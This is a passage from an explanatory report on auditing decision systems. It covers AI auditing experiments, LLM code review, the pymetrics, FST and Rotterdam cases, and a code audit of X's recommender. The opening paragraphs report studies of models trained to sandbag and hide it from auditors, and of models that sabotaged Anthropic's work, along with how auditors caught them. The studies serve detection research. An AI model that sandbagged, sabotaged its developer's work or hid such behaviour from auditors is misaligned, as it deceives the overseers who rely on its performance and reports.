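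After the game, the two teams tried more techniques together, including adding noise to the weights and decomposing internal activity into interpretable features. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success by people who already know which models are sandbagging is not strong evidence that they could have identified them without knowing. They also decline to estimate detection rates from one team of auditors and ten models, five of which came from a practice round. In that round, the opposing team made only a token effort, and the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models without accusing any harmless model. The rules of the main game also favoured white-box methods, because the opposing team could tune its models against the black-box checks it expected but could not train them against white-box detectors.

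Auditors do much better when the model does not try to hide its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind game at Anthropic with three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, or possibly in total. A human researcher then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but these had little effect on the average scores, and the researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations.

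That researcher does similar work in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, so this was a test of internal auditing. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly on the company's own work, and Treutlein and colleagues thought they were hard to distinguish from the harmless models without data resembling that work. An outsider who didn't know what Anthropic's engineers ask of their models would have found the saboteurs harder to identify, although they could also be detected in some unrelated programming tasks.

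### Prediction models and the data behind them

Most systems audited for fairness are much simpler than a chatbot. They take in a few dozen facts about a person and return a score, as the hiring tool does. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how well an AI auditor handles such models. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies, each with one flaw: a group of patients whose risk it underestimated, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or an implausible jump in the prediction at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, with access only to their predictions.

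It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The flaws were large. The underestimated groups made up between 6% and 13% of patients, and a member whose risk the original model put at 50% would have been given about 27% by the flawed model. Theory suggests that queries will easily find faults this large and frequent, and the experiment supports this. The experiment did not include anything as rare as a rule that affects one applicant in 100,000. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, though they wrote it knowing which three kinds to look for.

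The AI auditor also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something in the model that was too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not there. A hospital that acted on every report would have wasted a lot of effort.

Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks. The auditor's descriptions of the networks hardly improved, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% without the weights. But neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison cannot show whether weights help an auditor find one.

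Medical language models are harder to audit by query, and the difficulty depends on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to identify biases planted in clinical models. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Its success with black-box tools correlated closely with how often a model openly used the bias in its written reasoning. A model that marks down older patients without mentioning their age is therefore harder to catch. Most scoring software poses the same difficulty because it gives no reasons.

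Auditors who cannot query a system often have to work from whatever data the auditee sends. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated such audits for two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to measure differences between groups, one of the simplest audit tasks. They found that stripping down or anonymising records on individuals, which companies do to protect privacy, can greatly increase the error in those measurements.

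A smaller sample alone makes an auditor's estimate less precise. The hiring model that selects 30% of one group and 21% of another has an impact ratio of 0.70. With records on 1,000 applicants from each group, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.82. If the vendor releases only 50 records from each group, and they show the same selection rates, the interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.39, so the auditor can't say which group the tool favours.

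### Reading code, by people and by machines

In the 1970s, software engineers were already measuring how well people find faults in code. Fagan (1976), who developed formal code inspection at IBM, reported a project in which inspections caught 82% of the errors that were eventually found. That figure leaves out errors nobody found. Myers (1978) avoided this problem by giving 59 experienced professionals a small program whose 15 errors he already knew. On average, they found about a third of them. Reading the code worked about as well as running it, though individual results varied greatly. The best results came from pairs who worked separately and then combined their findings.

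These are historical figures for short programs and human readers. AI systems now do much of this reading, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measures how much they catch. A Claude model wrote solutions, typically a few lines each, to 540 small programming problems, and an OpenAI model audited them. All 110 faulty solutions had passed the tests supplied with the problem but failed a hidden set, so the supplied tests had already filtered out the obvious mistakes.

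One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty solutions. Eight independent readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct solutions. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0% of the correct solutions. Pooling the models' readings found more faults, as pooling had for Myers's programmers, but it also produced more false alarms. A newer model that spent longer reasoning caught 32.7% in four readings and flagged 10.7% of the correct solutions.

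The auditor's instructions also affected the results. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to "find what the visible tests do not cover", the number of programs it flagged in one reading of 56 faulty solutions rose from 10 to 25. With research code, where the auditor saw no tests, it caught 87.7% of faulty programs but also objected to 68.7% of correct ones. It objected to some programs because they didn't solve the whole problem, although their authors had been asked for only one step. After Dong made the step clear, false alarms fell to 36.0%, but detection also fell, to 72.8%.

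Many of the faults the auditors missed were arguably not violations of the written specification. Three families of models never flagged 57 of the 110 faulty solutions. For 44 of those, two AI raters agreed that the specification did not make clear what the program should do. Code auditors need a definite claim or rule to check the code against. If a vendor promises only that its tool is "fair", neither a person nor a machine can identify which line breaks the promise.

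Dong also tested how well audits catch errors in the records that auditees write about themselves. He prepared 74 faulty sets of research results. In 49, the report, results file and log did not fully match, and an automatic cross-check caught every case. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three, and the cross-check caught none. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct result from the code. An auditor who receives only a company's paperwork can check whether it is consistent, but consistent paperwork can still be false. Luo and colleagues (2025), whom Dong cites, likewise found that an AI auditor detects flaws in automated research far better with the code and logs than with the finished paper alone.

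A company's claims about its code are harder to check than its arithmetic. Dong also cites a test by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) in which the best models detected 46.7% of real discrepancies between scientific papers and their accompanying code. That task resembles an external code audit, where the auditor compares a program with the vendor's description of it.

### A very large codebase

Small functions are very different from the millions of lines of code behind a large platform. *RepoAudit* (2025) describes an AI agent that follows the flow of a program across whole projects. On 15 real projects, it found 40 genuine bugs, and 78% of its reports were correct. In nine well-known open-source projects, it found 185 previously unreported bugs, 174 of which developers have confirmed or fixed. Nobody knows how many it missed there. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so current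 systems can probably do better.

An outside auditor with two weeks and a very large codebase used to have to choose which small part to read. With AI the auditor can have all of it read, several times over, and spend the two weeks on checking what comes back. How much checking that involves depends mostly on how rare the faults are. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, 100 of them faulty, and that Dong's rates for eight readings apply. The machine would flag

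$$0.30\times 100 + 0.16\times 9{,}900 = 30 + 1{,}584 = 1{,}614$$

functions, of which fewer than one in fifty would be faulty. The auditor would have about a sixth as much code to read, and 70 faults would remain in the part that the machine had passed.

Machine reading helps an outside audit find faults but does little to help it rule them out. It is most useful where a false alarm is quick to dismiss. For example, an auditor could check a report of the surname rule with one query. But if the machine flags the threshold for one job category as possibly too high, someone has to find out why the company set it there, which may take a day of interviews. The auditor can also read a random sample of the unflagged functions to estimate how much the machine has missed.

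### Planted faults and real ones

Games and planted bugs are good for measuring what one kind of access adds when everything else stays the same. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the same people examined the same models after gaining permission to retrain them. This came close to isolating the effect of that permission, but they also had more time.

It is less clear how far the results apply to real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually in training, because brief extra training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than a model that learned to underperform by accident. The experimenters also decide how many systems are faulty (two of the five models in the sandbagging game), so the results can't be used to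 estimate how often real organisations hide problems. In a game, the auditee hands over everything the rules promise. The game ends when the auditors submit their answers, so it provides no evidence on whether a company would fix what they found.

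## Case reports: outside experts who read the code of decision systems

Few reports exist of outsiders reading the code of a working decision system. In the three cases here, a hiring company invited auditors in, a judge ordered a crime laboratory to open its code to a defence expert, and journalists used freedom-of-information law to get a city's welfare-fraud model.

### pymetrics: an invited audit of a hiring tool

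pymetrics is a startup that screens job applicants by having them play online games. To build a model for a particular job, it asks the employer's high performers in that job, typically 50 to 100 people, to play twelve games. The games yield 64 measurements of traits such as willingness to take risks. A standard machine-learning method then looks for patterns that separate these employees from a sample of earlier players, and the finished model recommends applicants who play like the employees.

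If the employees a model learns from are mostly white men, it might learn to prefer white men. pymetrics said it prevented this by testing every model before release on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their gender and race. If the impact ratio for any group fell below 0.8, the threshold in the US "four-fifths rule", the company would retrain or abandon the model. In summer 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University checked whether the source code did this. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues reported the results in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

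pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, and none of it depended on the result. They could publish whatever they found, except for the company's code, data and internal manuals, but had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it in public. The lead auditor, Christo Wilson, also promised not to work for a competitor. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section on model training redacted at the company's request.

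The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up. It held the company's code modules and eight "notebooks", documents in which a data scientist runs a program step by step. One notebook was a blank template, and the other seven came from finished projects. Of those seven, pymetrics had picked five at random and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The seventh came with all the data used to train and test its model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned.

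The auditors confirmed from the code that the program calculated the impact ratio as the company's documentation described, for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups. They also found that the training datasets contained no demographic information, so the program did not use any in training.

The auditors then tried to trick the program into releasing a biased model. They imagined a dishonest client who supplied data only from white men, or who had one employee play the games 50 times and presented the results as coming from 50 people. Every attempt failed because the program either could not find a model that passed the fairness test or found one that passed despite the bad data.

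The code implemented the fairness test correctly, and Wilson and colleagues write that all paths through the code lead to it. This is true for someone who works through the notebook as intended, but a data scientist could skip the test and upload the model anyway, and the live system did not repeat the test. To make sure that every model was tested, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed before release. The auditors thought, based on the review's design, that this gave reasonable protection, since two people would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

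Last, the auditors examined how pymetrics handled missing data. Some players skip a game or lose their connection, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so this method could have distorted the fairness test. The auditors took 8,120 players with complete records, deleted some of their values and compared seven ways of filling them in again. The median was the least faithful to the original data. But when they retested a pymetrics model on data filled in by the other methods, the impact ratio hardly changed, and the model still passed at both of pymetrics' usual cut-offs. The auditors could have learned from the code that the program used the median, but they needed the data and a trained model to find out that this made little difference.

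The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to some limits. They assumed that the company was acting in good faith and had given them the code it actually used. They also watched a data scientist train and deploy a model, which gave them some evidence that the code was genuine, though much weaker evidence than comparing hashes would have. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith. It still rates this audit far above the audit of HireVue, in which the auditor examined documents about a single assessment and did not itself analyse the company's data or models.

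### What the pymetrics audit left out

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise. They also left out models customised for particular clients and the company's yearly fairness checks on models already in use.

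In 2021 the auditors published a paper about the work, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), at FAccT, the main conference on fairness in algorithms. Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, and the last listed was the company's chief executive. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, treated the paper as a leading example of research with a conflict of interest. They objected that pymetrics had funded the audit and set its scope, and they doubted that the paper would have been submitted if the results had gone against the company. They also thought the auditors had accepted a very narrow definition of fairness. pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

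The auditors had answered part of this in the paper. According to a footnote, pymetrics contributed to the manuscript's background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. Wilson adds that the audit team alone wrote the original report. On scope, pymetrics was interested in testing combinations of race and gender, according to the paper, but US regulators did not recognise these as categories. The company might have faced a lawsuit if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations.

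Young and colleagues acknowledge that the authors disclosed the arrangement but don't think disclosure makes the work independent. The objection about co-authors is weaker against the original report, because no pymetrics employee wrote it and anyone can read it. The objection about scope applies to both documents. Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit-training organisation ForHumanity, went further in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). He described reports like those on pymetrics and HireVue as "a consulting gig", because no common standards for such audits existed.

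The auditors acknowledged that they could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job, a limitation that proved more important than the dispute over authorship. The group consisted of past players who had chosen to answer a demographic survey. pymetrics said that more than 75% of players did so, and it supplied an internal study suggesting that those who answered were not unusual. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring and noted that the yearly checks should catch any model that treated real applicants differently, but they had not audited those checks.

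Six years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined real applicants, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or veto the research. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But of the 772 individual positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.8 that was also statistically significant. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

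Pooling can hide a disparity like this. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black candidates apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the model recommends 60 white and 42 Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.70. For the second, it recommends 50 white and 60 Black candidates. Across both jobs the ratio is

$$\frac{(42+60)/200}{(60+50)/200}=\frac{0.51}{0.55}\approx 0.93$$

which looks fine, although the Black candidates for the first job would probably not think so.

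The 2020 auditors may have read the code correctly despite these results. They had confirmed that the standard program tested each model on a reference group before release, but a model can pass that test and still fail with the people who apply for a particular job. Some of the failing models may also have been customised, or built before or after the version that the auditors read. Bommasani and colleagues knew the race of only about 40% of applicants, and they warn that a low impact ratio does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. The audit report's summary does not clearly separate the code from its effects. It states that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", which many readers would take as a statement about real applicants.

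By then Harver owned pymetrics. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). It had hired a different firm to audit its games platform under New York City's hiring law, according to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025).

### New York's DNA software: a review ordered by a court

DNA-matching software resembles the systems that AI auditors examine because it turns messy data into a number that can strongly influence a decision about a person. But much of it relies on statistical formulas that people wrote, not on machine learning, so the code contains far more of what determines the result than it would in a machine-learned system.

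New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's crime laboratory, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010. FST estimated how strongly a mixed DNA sample, such as one from a gun that several people had handled, pointed to a particular suspect. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017, and for more than five years successfully resisted defence lawyers' requests to see the code.

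The defence first tried to do without the code. Torres, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, describes how a colleague, Clinton Hughes, recruited college interns and built a program meant to perform the same calculations as FST. They ran it on the laboratory's own test samples. The two programs often agreed, but when they didn't, the team could not work out why or tell which program was at fault.

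In 2016 Valerie Caproni, the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson*, ordered the laboratory to give its source code to the defence. The Federal Defenders, who represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, hired Nathaniel Adams of the firm Forensic Bioinformatic Services to review it. He was the first defence expert to read the code. The judge's order also barred him from revealing the details of his findings, so defendants in other cases could not use them.

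Adams found that FST did not calculate its results in the way the laboratory had described in sworn testimony and published papers. The program compares DNA at 15 positions, where different people carry different variants. For each position it calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the suspect did not:

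$$\text{LR}=\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{suspect contributed})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{suspect did not contribute})}$$

A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favour. FST multiplies the ratios across positions to get its final figure, but it contained a function that left some positions out. For each position, the function added up how common the variants found in the sample were in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97% in any of them, FST ignored that position without alerting the user.

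This could change how strong a result sounded in court. Suppose the ratios for 14 positions multiply to 50 and the ratio for the last position is 0.1. With all 15 positions, the result is 5, which the laboratory described as "limited" support for the prosecution's account. Without the last position, it is 50, or "moderate" support.

The laboratory had taken FST offline soon after introducing it in April 2011, and changed the program before bringing it back in June. It did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST. In a 2017 affidavit, one of the laboratory's assistant directors defended the decision not to report it, saying the change had not affected the program's methodology.

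Testing that defence required running the program. In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST with the function switched on and off, using the 439 mixed samples from the laboratory's own validation of the program. The function dropped data from 104 of them (23.7%), which pushed results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in a sample. The researchers found no sign that the laboratory had set out to harm defendants and thought the function was a sloppy fix for another problem. The frequencies in a sample sometimes added up to more than 100%, which should be impossible, so the laboratory had discarded positions that came close to that limit.

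Matthews and colleagues were not neutral, since they included Adams and two defence lawyers, one of them Hughes. The laboratory never released the original version of FST, so the team had to imitate it by disabling the function in the later version. But their central finding is easy to check, because anyone can read the function in the code.

Anyone can now read FST's source code because the news organisation ProPublica asked the judge to lift her order, and the laboratory did not oppose the request. ProPublica then posted the code online, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The laboratory had already replaced FST with a newer program, but its lawyer wrote that it would continue to defend the old one, as ProPublica's *Federal judge unseals New York crime labs software for analyzing DNA evidence* reported. Defence lawyers asked the state's inspector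 general to investigate and called for a review of every case FST might have affected.

### STRmix and TrueAllele

The newer program was STRmix, whose best-known competitor in American courts is TrueAllele, made by the company Cybergenetics. A legal brief in the AI Incident Database cites a case in which two such programs reached different conclusions about the same mixed sample. According to the brief, this is not a flaw in itself, since companies are free to design their own models, but their design choices can affect results that look objective. The brief therefore argues that defendants need to see how the programs work and be able to examine those choices.

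In February 2021 a New Jersey appeals court accepted much the same argument in *State v. Pickett* and ordered that the defence receive TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert read the code under supervision. The program had about 170,000 lines, and the company estimated that a careful reader covers ten lines an hour, so one person would have needed about eight and a half years of full-time work. An expert could now use AI systems to read that much code quickly, but only if the terms of access allow it.

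The main dispute over STRmix has been whether it is reliable enough to use as evidence. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, a trial judge excluded a STRmix result, but a federal appeals court reversed the exclusion in March 2021, relying on published tests and the program's wide acceptance among scientists. Neither of the 2021 rulings binds courts elsewhere in the country. The two federal exclusions that Jin and colleagues described were also based on the laboratory's testing, which a defendant can challenge without seeing any code. But FST had also passed a validation study, and its undisclosed function was discovered only when someone read the code.

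### Rotterdam: code, model and training data

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* examined the system and published their findings in 2023. The city had not hired them. Hartmann and colleagues group the investigation with audits by researchers and civil society, who typically get little access to the systems they study. These journalists, however, obtained the code, the trained model and the training data.

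The code and its documentation showed that the model used 315 inputs, including a person's age, gender and command of Dutch, the length of their last relationship, and caseworkers' subjective impressions of them. A reader could object to some of these without running the model, since it is hard to see why the length of a relationship should count towards a suspicion of fraud. But the list of inputs did not show whether a long relationship raised or lowered the score, or by how much. The model had learned that from past investigations and stored it in hundreds of decision trees, where the effect of one input can depend on many others.

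To find out, the journalists had to run the model. They could change one fact about an invented person, such as gender, and see how the score changed. With the training data, they could also compare scores between groups and check whether the people with high scores were those the city had caught breaking the rules. Women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch tended to get higher scores, and the model did little better than choosing people at random.

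The training data came from past investigations, and the people Rotterdam chose to investigate may differ from everyone it later scored. The journalists' comparisons between groups are therefore less certain than their findings about how changing a single fact affects a person's score. The city had stopped using the model by the time they published.

### Comparing the cases

Reading the code worked best when the question was about a rule that someone had written. Adams found a rule that the laboratory had not disclosed. The Northeastern auditors confirmed that pymetrics' program contained the fairness test the company had promised and that no demographic data entered the training. In Rotterdam, the most important rule came from training the model, and the code showed only what had gone into that training.

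Adams could also compare FST's code with the laboratory's detailed published method, and the Northeastern team could compare pymetrics' code with the company's step-by-step documentation of its fairness test. A reader who didn't know that FST was supposed to use all 15 positions might have mistaken the function for ordinary data cleaning. Wilson and colleagues think their audit succeeded in large part because pymetrics had already written down practices that an outsider could check.

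In all three cases, the auditors needed data to learn how much a rule mattered. Matthews and colleagues had to run 439 samples to show that the function in FST mattered in practice, and the pymetrics auditors needed thousands of players' records to show that the median was close to one. When pymetrics' models were used on real applicants, the disparities appeared in outcome records that the auditors had not been asked to examine.

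The way auditors got access probably also affected what they found. A company that expects to fail has little reason to invite auditors, so invited audits are likely to produce more passes than audits of a random sample would. Defence lawyers go to court for code when they already suspect a fault, as they did with FST, so court-ordered reviews may find more faults than a random sample would. Published audits are also selective, because the public would not learn of an audit that went badly under a confidentiality agreement. HireVue promoted its audit in a press release, although the audit covered only a test for early-career candidates and not the company's whole hiring process, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021).

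Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate how often decision software contains hidden rules, or how often an outside reader would find them. They do show that an outside reader can find a serious fault that official approval and years of use in court had not revealed. They also show that a competent audit can answer a narrow question correctly even though one job in ten fails the same standard in practice.

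## A code audit of X's recommendation system

Researchers who audit online platforms almost never read the source code. In 2025, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak reviewed 176 audits and found only one that did, a study of 59 open-source news apps. None examined the code of a recommender system, the software that picks and orders the posts in a user's feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which cites this review, examines the recommender system code of X, formerly Twitter.

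X first published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that any interested person would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer worked from the version X published in September 2025. Unlike the experts who read the code of pymetrics and FST, they had no engineers to question and no agreement or court order entitling them to see more than X had published.

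### How the audit worked

The release contains about 615,000 lines, mostly in Scala and Java, spread over dozens of services. One person would need about 30 years to read it at ten lines an hour, the pace Cybergenetics estimated for TrueAllele. Bekavac and Mayer therefore read selectively. They used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and follow references, and checked every claim about the code themselves. Even a complete reading would miss much of what shapes the feed, because X left out the production configuration and the prompts for Grok, its language model.

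Their procedure starts at the timeline a user sees and works backwards:

1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed. The authors used X's help pages and its executives' posts only to decide where to look, and relied on the code for their findings about it.
2. Open the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of those components.
3. Check that the pipeline behind the timeline actually reaches the component, and set aside any code that it does not reach.
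4. Trace every signal the component uses back to its source, until the source turns up in the release or the trail ends at something X did not publish.
5. Assign the component to one of four classes, and record every trail that leaves the release as a "dead-end".

The classes describe how much an outsider can learn about a component:

- Class I, fully inspectable: the release includes both the logic and its settings. One example is the formula for an account's reputation score. It starts from PageRank, which rates an account highly if highly rated accounts follow it, and converts this to a scale from 0 to 100 by calculating 130 + 5.21 ln(PageRank). An auditor can work out from this that a tenfold higher PageRank adds about 12 points.
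- Class II, parameter-dependent: the logic is visible, but X can change the values it runs with. For instance, the program multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author, but 0.75 is only the default.
- Class III, interface only: the program calls a service whose workings X did not publish. An auditor can see that Grok attaches labels to each post, and which labels the program uses, but not how Grok chooses them.
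- Class IV, opaque: only a name appears. The code refers to a table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into people's feeds, but nothing in the release explains what makes a post evergreen.

### One post's route through the code

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a reply by an author who has X's blue checkmark, which anyone can get by buying a subscription. The viewer does not follow this author.

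When the viewer opens the "For You" feed, the program gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. It finds the reply through a component that merges about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each one supplies. The program then applies fully inspectable rules to discard duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts the viewer has already seen.

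Next, the program fetches the author's verification status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this on, Grok's labels. All three come from outside services. So does the main ranking model, Navi, which predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like the post. The program multiplies each probability $p_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. It then reduces the total twice, once because the post is a reply and once because the viewer does not follow its author. With the default settings, each reduction is a multiplication by 0.75:

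$$\text{score}=0.75\times0.75\times\sum_{i=1}^{15}w_i\,p_i=0.5625\sum_{i=1}^{15}w_i\,p_i$$

A reply that started with a score of 10 would therefore end with about 5.6 and rank below an original post with a score of 6 from someone the viewer follows. An auditor cannot tell whether the reply would start with 10, because the starting score depends on Navi and the weights.

Four optional filters then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the program combines the remaining posts with advertisements, account suggestions and other modules at positions written into the code. One module, a video carousel, draws on a product whose code is missing from the release.

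### What the release left out

The code contains 30 ranking weights, all with a published default of zero. Those defaults would give every post a score of zero, so X must use other values in production. The code allows any value from −10,000 to 10,000 for 22 of the weights, so a reader cannot tell whether X rewards or penalises those kinds of engagement.

The missing values of these weights are one of the 13 dead-ends that Bekavac and Mayer found in code that the feed depends on. Another is the set of switches that turn Grok's labels and several other components on or off. Four dead-ends concern ranking: Navi, an alternative model called Phoenix, the service that matches posts to interests, and the settings and data behind the reputation score. Three concern Grok: how it produces its labels, how X defines them, and which topics its category numbers stand for. The other four are the table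 of evergreen posts, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the non-blue verification badges, and the video product.

An outsider therefore cannot learn from the release how much the paid checkmark affects ranking, or how often Grok's labels cause X to remove legitimate posts. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they expect some gaps, since X has trade secrets and spammers would exploit a full account of its filters. But an outsider cannot judge from the release whether either reason justifies a particular omission.

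The release also contains code that the feed no longer uses. X rebuilt the "For You" feed around a single pipeline in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Their files refer to 36 settings that the current release does not define. These settings look just like dead-ends, and some are for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Bekavac and Mayer found no pipeline that still ran those filters, but an auditor who missed this might have reported that X was hiding its settings for suppressing competitors. They write that they would have made such errors themselves if they had not checked which code the feed reaches.

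Some readers of the 2023 release made such errors. According to early reports, Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) showed that the code belonged to Spaces, the company's audio chat product. Others announced that they had found the ranking parameters, but they had actually found settings for the search engine.

### Grok's labels

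The 2025 code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post. These include the four labels behind the filters, a "slop" score and a judgement of whether the post is low quality. The release does not define "slop" or "low quality". In 2023, Twitter published the design and training code of a classifier for abusive posts, along with the eight labels it used, but not its weights or training data. Bekavac and Mayer see a move away from models that researchers could have examined if they had further access.

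The contrast is real but easy to overstate. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that the 2023 release lacked even the training code for most kinds of policy violation. Grok's labels are also off by default in the 2025 code. Musk had announced that a light version of Grok would take over recommendations, but outsiders could not tell from the release how far this had gone. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* cites the uncertainty about Grok's role as a reason to doubt that publishing part of the code brings clarity.

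One of the labels records whether a post leans left, right or neither. A comment in the code states that this label "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking factor or model input that used it. But the program can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it served to each viewer, though this logging is off by default. They also could not rule out that services outside the release use the label or the counts.

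Language models also make past decisions harder to reconstruct. Grok labels a post once and the program stores the result, so every viewer's feed depends on the same label. An auditor who later ran the same model on the same post might get a different label. To find out why X filtered a particular post, the auditor would need the stored label as well as the model.

### Boosts for paying users

In March 2023, X's program multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The July 2023 version also multiplied the scores of creators eligible to sell subscriptions by 1.1 for followers and 1.3 for others. By September 2025, X had deleted these boosts or left them in code that the feed no longer ran. Anyone can confirm these changes by comparing the versions of the code.

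Paying for verification may still improve a post's ranking. The 2025 program passes an author's verification status to Navi, which may raise or lower the post's score in response. An older recommendation service, which X's push-notification code still calls, by default places posts by authors with a blue checkmark ahead of all others.

Readers of the code in 2023 could not tell how many more people saw the boosted posts. Narayanan warned against assuming that a doubled score meant a doubled audience, because the score only affects the order of posts. If the best other post in a viewer's feed scores 8, doubling a post's score from 5 to 10 moves it to the top, but doubling it from 3 to 6 does not. People's reactions to the post then affect who sees it next. Only Twitter could have measured the total effect, by running the feed with and without the boost.

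Early critics identified most of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer later mapped. Messing saw no sign that the published code was fake, but pointed out that important parameters, input features and model weights were missing. He also noted that researchers would need data from Twitter to test the system, and that Twitter had just raised the price of that data to $500,000 a year. Narayanan thought the missing data mattered more than the code, arguing that two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

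Narayanan considered the ranking formula, which was not in the code, the most important disclosure of 2023. Twitter adjusted the weights too often to keep them there, so it published them in a separate file. In that file, the predicted chance of a reply that the author would answer counted 150 times as much as the predicted chance of a like. The 2025 release contained no such figures for the new ranking system.

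### What more an auditor would need

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four additions to releases of this kind:

- the prompts, training objectives and measured performance behind each of Grok's labels
- the production values of the settings, including the 30 weights and the switch for Grok, for each version of the system that X is testing on users
- a list of the pipelines that each product uses, with dead code removed or marked
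- new releases in step with changes to the live system

With the production values, auditors could fully inspect the parameter-dependent components. It is less clear what they would need for Grok. The paper says in one passage that auditors could do without Grok's weights, but in another it includes both prompts and weights in what X would have to release. An auditor who wants to know how Grok would label a particular post seems to need both, because the prompt alone does not determine the label.

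They also suggest narrower requests. To measure how much the checkmark affects a post's score, for example, an auditor could ask X to score matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off. X could supply those scores without revealing Navi's weights. They hope researchers will make such requests to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some non-public data.

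### The 2026 release

By the time Bekavac and Mayer published their audit in November 2026, X had released a rewritten system in a separate repository. They did not examine it, because they had started before it appeared and X's help pages still referred to the old one. X released the first version of the new system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next major update followed on 15 May, more than 16 weeks later, according to nisalrenuja's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

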